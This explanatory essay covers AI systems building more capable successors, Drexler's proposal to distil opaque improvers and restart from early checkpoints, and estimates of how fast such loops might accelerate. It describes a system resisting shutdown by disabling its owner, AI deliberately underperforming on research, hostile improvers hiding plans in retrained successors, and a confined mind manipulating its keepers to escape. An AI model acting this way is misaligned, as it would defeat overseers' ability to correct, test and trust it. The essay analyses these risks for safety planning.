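# AI systems that build more capable successors: whether this ability comes before dangerous AI agents, and whether developers can restart from an early checkpoint

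## What it means for AI to build better AI, and what makes an agent dangerous

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. Researchers have speculated about it since the 1960s, but no working example existed when Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. By July 2026, it looked close enough that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare for it. According to IFP, a policy institute in Washington, the signatories believed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and development, and that this would pose serious risks.

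One of those risks is an AI agent that pursues its own long-range goals against human wishes. Such agents might arrive before or after AI systems can build better AI. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler assumed that either the ability to build better AI would come first, or developers could make it come first by returning to an early, harmless copy of the system and developing it along another path.

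### Good's argument

Most later discussion starts from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people build one such machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
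3. So the machine can design machines better than any person can, and it could design one better than itself.
4. That better machine can do the same. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

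The third step doesn't necessarily follow. A machine that surpasses human designers can improve on their designs, but it may not be able to improve on its own. Yampolskiy says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one. He reports that the philosopher David Chalmers supported the step by assuming that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Under that assumption the step repeats without limit, but if the assumption is false, the process can stop quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it rewrote its own code, it might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. In 2025 the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate which of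 these patterns AI software follows.

Good's definition also implies that the machine would surpass everyone at strategy, persuasion and concealment, since these are intellectual activities too. On his definition, the gifted designer and the potentially dangerous agent are the same machine, so neither can come first. One could come before the other only if an AI can be good at building AI without being as good at other intellectual activities.

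### Editing oneself, building a successor, automating a laboratory

Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its own job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. A machine improving itself is a different process from a machine designing its replacement, but writers often use "self-improvement" for both, and lately for a third thing.

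In the narrow sense, AI that builds better AI is a system that edits itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines this as a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version both for its work and for further improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) separate the model from what they call the harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control code around it. The harness is the easiest part for the system to rewrite because both people and the system can read it. In nearly all the work surveyed, the system improves against a fixed signal that someone else chose, such as a set of software tests, and people check the outcome. Language models have mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

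An AI system might instead build a successor, a separate and more capable system that it helps to design, train or write. Yampolskiy arrived at this idea by questioning the word "self". If an improving program replaces most of its own code at every generation, little of the original remains, and it is simpler to say that the program is creating a different system that serves the same goals better. But it is uncertain whether the successor would serve the same goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) points out that an AI system training a stronger one faces the same difficulty as human developers, because training does not reliably produce the goals the trainer intended. He concludes that an AI system with goals of its own might have good reason not to build a successor. For people, a successor has a practical advantage over a system that edits itself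 while running, because they can test a separate system before using it.

In the third possibility, a research organisation makes AI models and AI takes over more and more of the steps, with no single machine improving itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work roughly between research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing time, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble data. AI can take on these tasks one at a time. One participant from a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. He chose the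 project, and the AI did most of the labour.

Yampolskiy called improvement by such mixed teams "indirect" recursive improvement. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that weak loops of this kind are arguably already running, for instance where AI tools tune training settings or help to design chips. In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the far end, where AI does all the work and a system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The wider usage covers all three processes, because it doesn't require the system that improves to be the one doing the work.

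People lose control differently in each case. In a laboratory, they would probably lose it gradually. Toner and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the research, people will be able to follow fewer of the results and have less time to review them, while competition still pushes companies to move fast. Observers disagree about how far this has gone. Some see the beginnings of Good's feedback loop in current practice, while others see a change more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

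### How developers make a model, and why they save copies

Today's language models are neural networks, very large calculations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and an automated training process adjusts them.

Pretraining comes first. The network processes a very large amount of text, and at each point it assigns probabilities to what comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual continuation, so a probability of 50 per cent gives a penalty of about 0.7, and 1 per cent gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training software slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Over many repetitions, the network gets good at predicting text and learns much of the knowledge that good prediction requires.

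Developers then turn the predictor into a useful assistant through post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests or another AI model. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability.

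Reinforcement learning rewards a model's behaviour without directly specifying its goals, so the model can learn something other than what its developers intended. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests in a simulated world. Each chest needed a key, and keys were always scarcer than chests, so collecting every key was a sound policy. When the researchers moved the system to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, including keys it had no use for. Collecting keys had become something like an aim. The mismatch was easy to see in this simple world, but in a large model whatever corresponds to an aim is spread across billions of weights, and Salib judged in 2024 that no one knew how to find it there. A system is opaque when people cannot read its knowledge and aims from its internal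 workings.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the system's weights at one moment, usually with whatever else the software needs to resume. Checkpoints let developers continue a long run after a crash instead of starting again from random weights. Researchers also use them to study how a system develops. Drexler says it is standard practice to keep backups and record the steps that led to each interesting result, so that researchers can retrace those steps, vary them, and examine the states in between.

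If reinforcement learning gives a model a bad habit, the developers can load the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and run a different course of reinforcement learning. The new model will keep everything pretraining put into the weights, without the changes made by the abandoned run. Redevelopment, the fallback in Drexler's assumption, applies the same method to the ability to build better AI. Developers restart from an early checkpoint and develop that ability again along a different, controlled path. They need a checkpoint from before the trouble began and some reason to believe it is harmless, which is harder to find when the system is opaque. Loading a checkpoint also doesn't reverse the later system's effects on the outside world, such as messages it sent, material it published or things it broke.

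### Two levels of danger from agents

Chen and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system that pursues a goal in a loop. The system observes the current state, such as the contents of some files, chooses an action, such as running a program, looks at the result, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when developers place it inside such a loop with tools and a memory.

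Limited agent harm is unauthorised or damaging action that an agent takes in pursuit of a task someone gave it, without evidence that it has long-range goals of its own. Salib imagines a household robot whose task is to clean rooms. It usually uses a vacuum cleaner, and learns to steal one when a house has none. The theft is unauthorised and leaves somebody worse off, but nothing suggests that the robot has any goal beyond cleaning rooms.

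Strong agent risk is the danger from an AI system that does form such goals and can carry out plans of wide scope against human wishes. Drexler's description of the path to it has several parts. The system gains broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals, makes plans for action on a global scale, and has effective means of carrying them out. Salib's version of a familiar parable supplies an example. A factory owner trains an AI system to make paper clips. The training rewards it for bending metal into the right shape, and bending metal is what it comes to pursue, at the expense of everything else. If somebody unplugs it, the bending stops. The system therefore has reason to disable the owner and anyone else who might reach the plug, and to seize as much metal as it can. (Salib allows readers to take words like "reason" and "goal" as metaphors for how a system acts.)

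The two levels differ in where the harm comes from, and only loosely in how large it is. An agent that deletes a hospital's records while tidying a disk does limited agent harm in this sense, even though the damage is terrible. The higher level doesn't require malice either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. They also insist that each step on the way to catastrophe needs its own evidence, so proving serious harm does not prove a complete path to losing control.

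In practice, it can be hard to tell an agent with long-range goals from one carrying out an ordinary assignment. More resources and continued operation help with almost any task, so either agent might seize computing power or avoid a shutdown. One such act is therefore weak evidence of long-range goals. The evidence would be stronger if the agent pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks, or when no assignment called for it.

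### Why the order matters

Suppose the ability to build successors comes before dangerous agents. People then have a system that is very good at designing AI and has no plans of its own. They can have it build whatever kind of successor they choose, test the results, discard what they dislike and try again. Mistakes will happen, but no one will be causing them on purpose. Drexler calls this a "non-adversarial" context, and his strategies for control rely on it.

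If dangerous agents come first, the system that writes the training code, builds the tests and reports the results may have a stake in those results. Toner and colleagues raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that AI agents could turn an automated research process towards their own goals. Anthropic describes a less deliberate version, in which the rare faults of today's models become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors. In either case, people might still keep control by other means, but they could no longer take for granted the builder's cooperation, which was the condition in Good's remark about docility.

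There are arguments for both orders. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, thinks that self-improvement could begin in a system that is unusually good at writing code but lacks strong general intelligence. That favours Drexler's order, although such a system still seems extremely dangerous to Turchin because it cannot model people or understand their goals. He also lists what an AI system would need before it could start improving itself, including a model of itself and the conclusion that its final goal calls for improvement. A system that met these requirements would already be some way towards strong agency. But the requirements apply to a machine that sets out to improve itself unprompted. In a laboratory, the staff decide that they want a better model, so the AI system doing the work doesn't need to conclude that its own goal calls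 for one.

Salib's reasoning counts against Drexler's assumption. He ranks three abilities by difficulty and expects them to appear in that order: recognising that a more capable AI system could be a threat, building one, and making sure that it shares its builder's goals. He finds this order reassuring because he expects an AI system that sees the threat before it can build a successor to hold back. But such a system would also understand its own situation and have aims to protect before it could do the work that people wanted from it, and it might do that work badly on purpose. It would still not pose strong agent risk unless it could also act on a large scale, so Salib's ranking weakens Drexler's assumption without refuting it.

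His ranking also depends on AI abilities rising more or less together, so that AI solves easier problems before harder ones. He grants that narrow systems such as chess programs never followed that pattern. General-purpose models follow it only roughly. The assessment that heise online covered in February 2026 found that they excel in complex settings but fail at tasks as simple as counting objects. A laboratory could therefore build AI that is superb at machine-learning research but poor at long-range scheming, or something closer to the reverse.

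## Drexler's 2015 proposal: use the improver early, and restart if necessary

Drexler wrote for a situation in which the technology has arrived before people are ready for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had explored the dangers of AI agents far more capable than people, and suggested that adequate solutions might be a long time coming. Drexler asked what developers could do in the meantime. He starts from four conditions:

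1. AI systems have just become able to improve AI recursively, at speed and with no set limit.
2. These systems are opaque, in both their contents and their workings.
3. People will use superintelligent systems widely, because the pressure to apply them is too strong.
4. Nobody has a fully adequate solution to the problems that superintelligent agents pose.

The third condition rules out leaving such systems alone, so Drexler looks for low-risk ways to use them. This would at least allow more time to study the problem of control, and at best superintelligent problem-solvers could help solve it.

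He also changes the meaning of "superintelligent". Where Good's definition required a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, Drexler separates the ability to learn from the skills that learning produces. An infant has almost no adult skills, yet people call it intelligent because of what it can learn. In the same way, a superintelligent learner might at a given moment be unable to do much at all. This lets him set two paths of development side by side:

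| Path to unsafe agents | Path to low-risk tools |
|---|---|
| AI systems improve recursively, with no guidance and no set end | Developers measure each round of improvement and can repeat it |
| A superintelligent system emerges | The rounds produce superintelligent learners that contain very little information |
| It gains broad knowledge of the world | Developers teach the learners specialised subjects |
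| It develops explicit long-range goals | The resulting specialists look for solutions to problems that people give them |
| It makes plans of global scope | They compute with the resources that people assign to them |
| It finds effective means to carry out its plans | They deliver an answer, which completes the task |

Most of the right-hand column resembles ordinary software development. The unusual step is producing a system that has very little knowledge but can learn almost anything.

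### The Improve operator

By the first condition, some AI system can already write AI systems more capable than itself. Drexler treats this ability as an operation with three inputs:

`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI`

The base-AI rewrites the object-AI. The metric for judging the result is performance on a suitably general set of tasks. The output, smarter-AI, is a third system. If developers use smarter-AI as the base for the next round, and its product for the round after that, they get Good's loop.

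No system in this proposal has to modify itself while running. Developers can put the same system in both of the first two places, and it then works on a copy of itself and leaves the original unchanged.

The developers choose the metric, and they can choose a different one:

`Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller-AI`

The product must still perform the tasks adequately, but the aim is now to make it as small as possible. For example, a base-AI might write a very compact program that can learn to play chess. Drexler sees no reason why an AI system that can improve other systems would refuse this task, which is ordinary engineering.

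His central step applies this second kind of improvement to the improver:

`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

MDL stands for minimum description length. The description length of a program is the number of bits it takes to write the program down in full, and distillation is the search for the shortest program that still does the job. Write L(A) for the length of a candidate system A, C for a course of lessons, and T for a set of tests. Distillation then amounts to this problem:

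minimise L(A), subject to: A, after learning from C, passes every test in T.

Most of the argument depends on the tests coming after the lessons. Suppose two candidates take the same language course and then pass every language test. The first is 10 million bits long. The second is identical except that it starts with 50,000 English words, at 50 bits each, which make it 2.5 million bits longer. The course teaches those words anyway, so they bring no advantage on the tests, and the shorter candidate wins. The shorter candidate can't work out the words before the course either. Drexler asks whether a guess would produce a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec.

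The same reasoning removes history, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. The remaining knowledge falls roughly within mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science. The ability to learn and to improve AI also remains, because the tests in T require it.

A very short program might take far too long to run, so *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed minimising a weighted sum of length and computation, with most of the weight on length. The 2015 version allows descriptions to call on a library of ready-made algorithms, some of them opaque. A few bits can then bring in a large amount of content that the length measure doesn't count, so somebody would have to vet the library separately.

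A deeper uncertainty is whether ability can be separated so cleanly from knowledge. Drexler points out that a deep learning system has a compact specification before training and acquires its large, opaque contents from data. But the compact specification cannot do AI research. In today's language models, that skill appears only after training, in the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of people and politics. Drexler allows for such entanglement and proposes distillation to undo it. He also observes that infants grow into professors without starting from any specific knowledge. But they do so through decades of the kind of experience in the world that his method would withhold. Only experiments could settle whether a learner could become good at AI research from much narrower experience.

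### Plans hidden inside useful structures

Drexler expects a distilled learner to carry no specific plans for the outside world, because plans also take up space. A plan to seize a data centre, for instance, needs some representation of data centres, their guards and a way past those guards. None of this helps a system learn mathematics or write better learning software, so distillation would tend to remove it.

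Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might embed a plan in structures it needs for its tasks, so that nobody could easily find the plan or remove it. He replies that nobody has to find it, because distillation can build a new, compact structure that does the same useful work, and the old one can be thrown away. Similarly, a programmer who suspects malicious code somewhere in a sorting routine can write a new routine.

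That works if the system writing the new routine is trustworthy. In the distillation formula, the initial-AI is both the system being revised and the reviser. If it already has aims of its own, it could write them into the new version. Checking the new version's length wouldn't reliably reveal this, because there is no general method for computing the shortest program that does a given job, so developers wouldn't know how much smaller it could have been. Drexler's 2019 report adds competition among diverse systems, which would help because a shorter program from one system would show that a longer one from another could have been smaller.

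Competition during distillation is a weaker defence against stored goals than against stored plans, because goals can be much shorter. An inclination to gather resources might take very few bits, and a capable learner with that inclination could work out a plan after it acquired knowledge of the world. Drexler relies mainly on avoiding hostile improvers in the first place. If the ability to improve AI comes before strong agent risk, the system that does the distilling has no hostile plan or goal to hide.

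### From learners to specialists

Developers next copy the distilled learner and teach each copy one subject, using a curriculum they have checked. Drexler calls control over these inputs "knowledge metering". Because developers know what they put in, they can limit what a specialist knows without being able to read its internal workings. One of his examples is a system that solves the combined structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft, which doesn't need to know anything about language or politics. A second round of distillation, after the teaching, can remove the specialist's ability to learn, so that it can still do its job but can't learn a new one.

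Developers can limit what they teach a system more easily than what it infers. Aircraft specifications, for example, also contain information about runways, fuel supplies and the size of pilots. Drexler accepts that the limits on what a system can infer will sometimes be clear and sometimes very hard to judge, especially when the teaching material includes informal knowledge of the world.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) gives some support to the idea of limiting information. Benthall uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how far an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. If so, a system cannot fully make up for missing facts by becoming cleverer. The argument is about prediction and does not settle how much a system could do with the facts it has.

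One specialist is of little use alone, so Drexler sketches an engineering system that combines several. One component discusses requirements with the customer and exchanges drawings. Another turns the conversation into a formal specification. Others generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue. The components that do the engineering don't process the customer's language, which matters only to the outermost component.

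Drexler admits that safe parts can form a risky whole. Engineering teams and market economies get very broad abilities by combining narrow specialists, and a collection of AI specialists could do the same. For example, a planner that works on abstract networks, a database of facts about companies, and a program that writes persuasive letters might each pass inspection alone. But if they were connected in a loop and given a goal, they could plan and run an influence campaign. Drexler says his techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could use them to assemble a system whose abilities are effectively unconstrained.

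He also asks which safeguards fail independently of one another, but does not say which of his own measures share a weakness. Suppose that metering, the second distillation and a restricted interface each fail one time in ten. All three would fail together one time in a thousand if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if a single fault defeated them all, perhaps because the same untrustworthy AI built them.

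### Vinge's objection to confinement

Drexler had already suggested in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could restrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and safely examine their results. Vinge replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, asks readers to imagine being confined to a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that after some years of thought, the prisoner could surely offer the masters "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take a little over five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge calls an ordinary mind running fast weak superhumanity, but he expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from a human one as much as a human mind differs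 from a dog's.

The objection applies more strongly to the older proposal, which restricted where the system could go, than to Drexler's 2015 proposal, which restricts what the system knows. Vinge's prisoner knows that there is an outside, understands the masters well enough to trick them, and wants to leave. A distilled learner would start with none of the relevant knowledge, and it couldn't work out who its keepers were even by reasoning about abstract problems for a million years.

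The objection still has some force where the engineering system interacts with people. The component that talks to customers has to understand them. The other components produce designs that people will build, and a design is a kind of helpful advice. If the designer had some aim beyond the aircraft, it could use the aircraft's design to pursue that aim.

Vinge had another argument against built-in rules, which is more relevant to Drexler's 2015 proposal. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Drexler's third condition accepts that this competition exists. He answers that specialist systems can be superhuman in their own fields, and that keeping learning separate from knowledge is good engineering anyway because it makes results easier to reproduce and systems easier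 to understand. This is more likely to persuade a company that wants a system to design aircraft than one that wants a single system to run its whole business. Drexler lists the costs and delays of safeguards as subjects for research but does not estimate them.

### Two uses of a checkpoint

One of Drexler's two uses for saved copies is redevelopment. For example, if developers suspect that an opaque system has begun to behave strategically, he suggests restarting the improvement process from a checkpoint without that problem and adding distillation steps along the way. This produces a different system, and the developers abandon the suspect one.

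The other use is a routine reset between tasks. Suppose a specialized AI system designs aircraft for a thousand customers in succession. It would learn a little about the world from each order, and if it remembered them all, it might piece together a good deal about its customers and their rivals. To prevent this, developers load the same saved copy at the start of every task and discard whatever the last task added. Drexler also recommends this for ordinary engineering reasons, because a system that always starts from the same state behaves more consistently and is easier to debug.

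A strict reset also throws away useful discoveries, so Drexler allows a looser version in which the system may keep its results in a standard, compact form, such as a theorem or a circuit diagram. The catalogue in the engineering system works this way. It is a memory outside the specialist, and its safety depends on how much other information an entry could carry. The same caution applies to present-day agents that write notes to files, because reloading the weights doesn't erase the notes.

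Resetting a system and redeveloping it require different kinds of saved copy. A reset can use a finished specialist that developers have tested at length, and they want the next run to go exactly as the tests did. Redevelopment has to start from a copy saved before the trouble began, because developers want a different outcome. A company could reset its systems thousands of times a day without learning whether it could redevelop one safely.

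### The ordering assumption in two forms

Drexler assumes that, on paths towards risky superintelligence, "the capacity for recursive improvement precedes strong AI-agent risk". If it doesn't, he assumes "at a minimum" that developers can return to an "early and non-problematic checkpoint" and reach that capacity first through "controlled redevelopment" along other paths. The second assumption is much easier to satisfy.

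For any development path p, let I(p) be the time when AI on that path first becomes capable of rapid, open-ended recursive improvement, and let D(p) be the time when strong agent risk first appears. Both are measured in months of development from the start of the path, and either is infinite if the event never happens. Let p₀ be the path that developers are actually following.

**Strong form:** I(p₀) < D(p₀).

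**Weak form:** there is an early, harmless checkpoint on p₀, and a path q leading on from that checkpoint, such that I(q) < D(q).

If the strong form is true and developers have kept a harmless checkpoint, the weak form is also true, because q can be the path they are already on. The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false.

Suppose a company trains a general model for four months and saves a checkpoint. It then trains the model to run simulated businesses over many simulated years, rewarding it for the final profit. By month 10 the model has broad knowledge, lasting goals of its own and the means to pursue them on a large scale. It would not have become capable of recursive improvement until month 14. So D(p₀) = 10 and I(p₀) = 14, and the strong form fails.

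Now suppose the company goes back to the month 4 checkpoint and trains the model on short, self-contained machine learning problems, each of which ends when the model hands in an answer. On this path, the model becomes capable of recursive improvement at month 16, and strong agent risk would not appear before month 22. The weak form therefore holds, with I(q) = 16 and D(q) = 22. The company gets an improver two months later in development time than on the original path, but it then has six months of development with an improver and no dangerous agent.

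The weak form also fails if designing better AI requires the same long-range planning that makes an agent dangerous, because D(q) then comes no later than I(q) on every path and no choice of checkpoint will help. Drexler nearly raises this concern in his appendix, where he remarks that working out means to an end is a continuum that includes circuit design and strategic planning. AI research lies somewhere between the two. Writing faster training code resembles circuit design, while deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next two years is closer to strategic planning.

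Even when the weak form is true, it means only that a good path exists. The company in the example must turn back before month 10, or keep control of a dangerous agent long enough to shut it down. It must also choose q from many possible paths, some of which may be worse than the one it left.

### Grounds for relying on the order

In 2015 Drexler assumed, without arguing for it, that the ability to improve AI comes before dangerous AI agents. He gives a short argument for this order in his 2019 report. In the usual story of an AI takeover, a system improves itself until it is capable enough to seize control. In that story, the skills needed to improve AI must come before the wider skills of modelling the world and carrying out a workable plan for power.

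This argument is sound for that story, in which self-improvement makes the agent dangerous. But an agent could also become dangerous through ordinary training by human engineers, as in the example of the simulated businesses, and in that case the argument doesn't apply.

Some people expect the opposite order. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a question on the forum LessWrong, KvmanThinking (2025) considers an AI system that wants to become more capable while keeping its present goals. Changing its own weights might change those goals. To do it safely, the system would need to understand itself extremely well, and a system that understood itself that well might already be able to take over without improving itself.

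One commenter in the same discussion replied that selection would favour less careful systems. If 99 agents out of 100 refuse to build a successor because it might not share their goals, the remaining one builds it. Another added that if AI systems gain any ability to improve themselves, their makers will have them use it. KvmanThinking answered that almost any system with goals would want to preserve them. The first two commenters' case looks stronger for present-day agents, which usually carry out a coding task without asking whether the result will compete with them. That makes the strong form more plausible but doesn't establish it, because an agent might become dangerous for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

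The weak form requires developers to recognise a harmless checkpoint, which is difficult. By Drexler's second condition, the system is opaque, so developers cannot inspect it for dangerous aims. They can test its behaviour, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. They can also choose a very early checkpoint, since a system at that stage is too weak and ignorant to do much harm. This is a good reason to trust the early system itself but a weaker reason to trust systems trained from it, because a harmless checkpoint may still contain tendencies that further training would strengthen.

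Going further back reduces this risk but discards more work. At the extreme, developers start again from random weights, which contain no aims, and the outcome depends entirely on how they train the new system. They also have to keep the old system from influencing that training, because data it produced might pass its traits to the new model. In 2019 Drexler made two further assumptions explicit: that researchers will have kept copies of the precursors, and that some earlier, harmless system could already serve as a link in the chain of improvement.

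The other time in the inequality, D, has no agreed definition, so nobody can check directly that I comes before D. Drexler asks what separates low-risk tools from high-risk agents, and how large a region people can confidently regard as safe, but he leaves both questions open. The Future of Humanity Institute also called the range of safe applications an open question when it announced the report.

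As a cautious substitute, developers could pick an earlier warning sign, such as an agent pursuing the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks, and require that the improver arrive before the sign appears. This would protect them only if the sign reliably came before the danger, and it would make them abandon some safe development paths.

Developers need enough time between I(q) and D(q) to distil a learner, teach the specialists and test them. If this work takes time w, they need I(q) + w < D(q). A gap of one day would satisfy the weak form but would be too short to be useful. Developers can widen the gap on their own path by no longer searching for "smarter" systems and running the operator with "smaller" as the metric, because they reach D only if they keep developing towards it. Under the third condition, however, their competitors may continue with "smarter". The time available then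 depends on how fast the competitors' systems improve, and on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

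## Eth and Davidson's 2025 estimate of whether the improvement loop would speed up

Once AI can build better AI, each round of improvement produces a better researcher and leaves harder problems for it to solve. The rounds get shorter only if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate which happens faster in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI can do all AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. Further progress then has to come from software, meaning everything except hardware: training methods, data, network designs and the tools around a model.

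Their illustration starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the easy ideas are now gone and the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers need three months to write. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time.

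If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The loop speeds up as long as the number of papers needed per doubling grows less than twofold each time, and slows down if it grows more than that.

### The returns parameter

Eth and Davidson express all this in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research ever done on the problem. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient. A new capability also counts as one doubling of efficiency if it raises the AI's useful output by as much as such a doubling would.

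Write A for software efficiency and C for cumulative research effort, and choose units in which both equal 1 when AI takes over the research. The definition of r then gives

A = C^r

With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research that AI does each month is proportional to A, so for some constant k

dC/dt = kA

To double A, the AI researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

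If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows three other cases. In each, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 321 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 38 months | 55 months |
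| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0 | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

The last column is the sum of an infinite series of shrinking doubling times, which is finite. Taken literally, it means software would become infinitely efficient in under five years. At r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* calls this outcome implausible because there is a limit to how efficient software can be on a given set of chips. As software approaches that limit, r falls towards zero and the doublings take longer again.

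Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson doubt that it lies just above the first AI able to do all of AI research. Humans are probably not the cleverest species possible, only the first on Earth clever enough to do science. Training such an AI will also probably take far more computation than a person's brain performs between birth and adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

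Training time could slow the loop much earlier. If every new generation needs months of training, a doubling that depends on a new generation can't happen in days. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, developers could train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

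The first doubling might also take much less than the roughly six months that Eth and Davidson estimate for 2025, when people still did most of the research. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained it could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson guess that this many copies might cut the doubling time to a month or two. They also allow that the first fully capable AI researchers may need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

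The times in the table are proportional to how long the first doubling takes. If that doubling takes one month, the series for r = 1.2 ends after about nine months. Even at r = 0.7, where the loop is slowing down, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months.

### Where the estimate comes from

Because r measures the return on research regardless of who does it, researchers can estimate it from past research by humans. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson found a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, so r is about 4. They warn readers to treat this figure with great caution. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that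 tracks trends in AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to the systems that might automate AI research, and Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested a value at least as high for language models. But the image recognition figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the number of automated researchers a set of chips can run depends on the computing power each one needs to operate. Epoch AI also measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, so any change in their average quality would distort the result.

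Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. Gains from better tools and from running models faster multiply the gains from better training, and this combined effect might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency measurements mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. They reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers made the historical gains with increasing computing power, whereas the loop would have a fixed amount.

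Eth and Davidson give no single central value, but the middle of their final range, in proportional terms, is 1, the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. They still consider an acceleration "at least decently likely". The historical data alone can't support even that much confidence, because each of their adjustments is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

### Whether extra researchers need extra chips

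The last of those adjustments has been the most disputed. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a laboratory gained a million brilliant researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to run. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson counts this among the strongest objections to a software-driven acceleration.

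Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that researchers and computing power ("compute") start with equal weight, and that a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers with the same compute. In the standard formula, research output rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, output less than doubles, however many researchers the laboratory adds.

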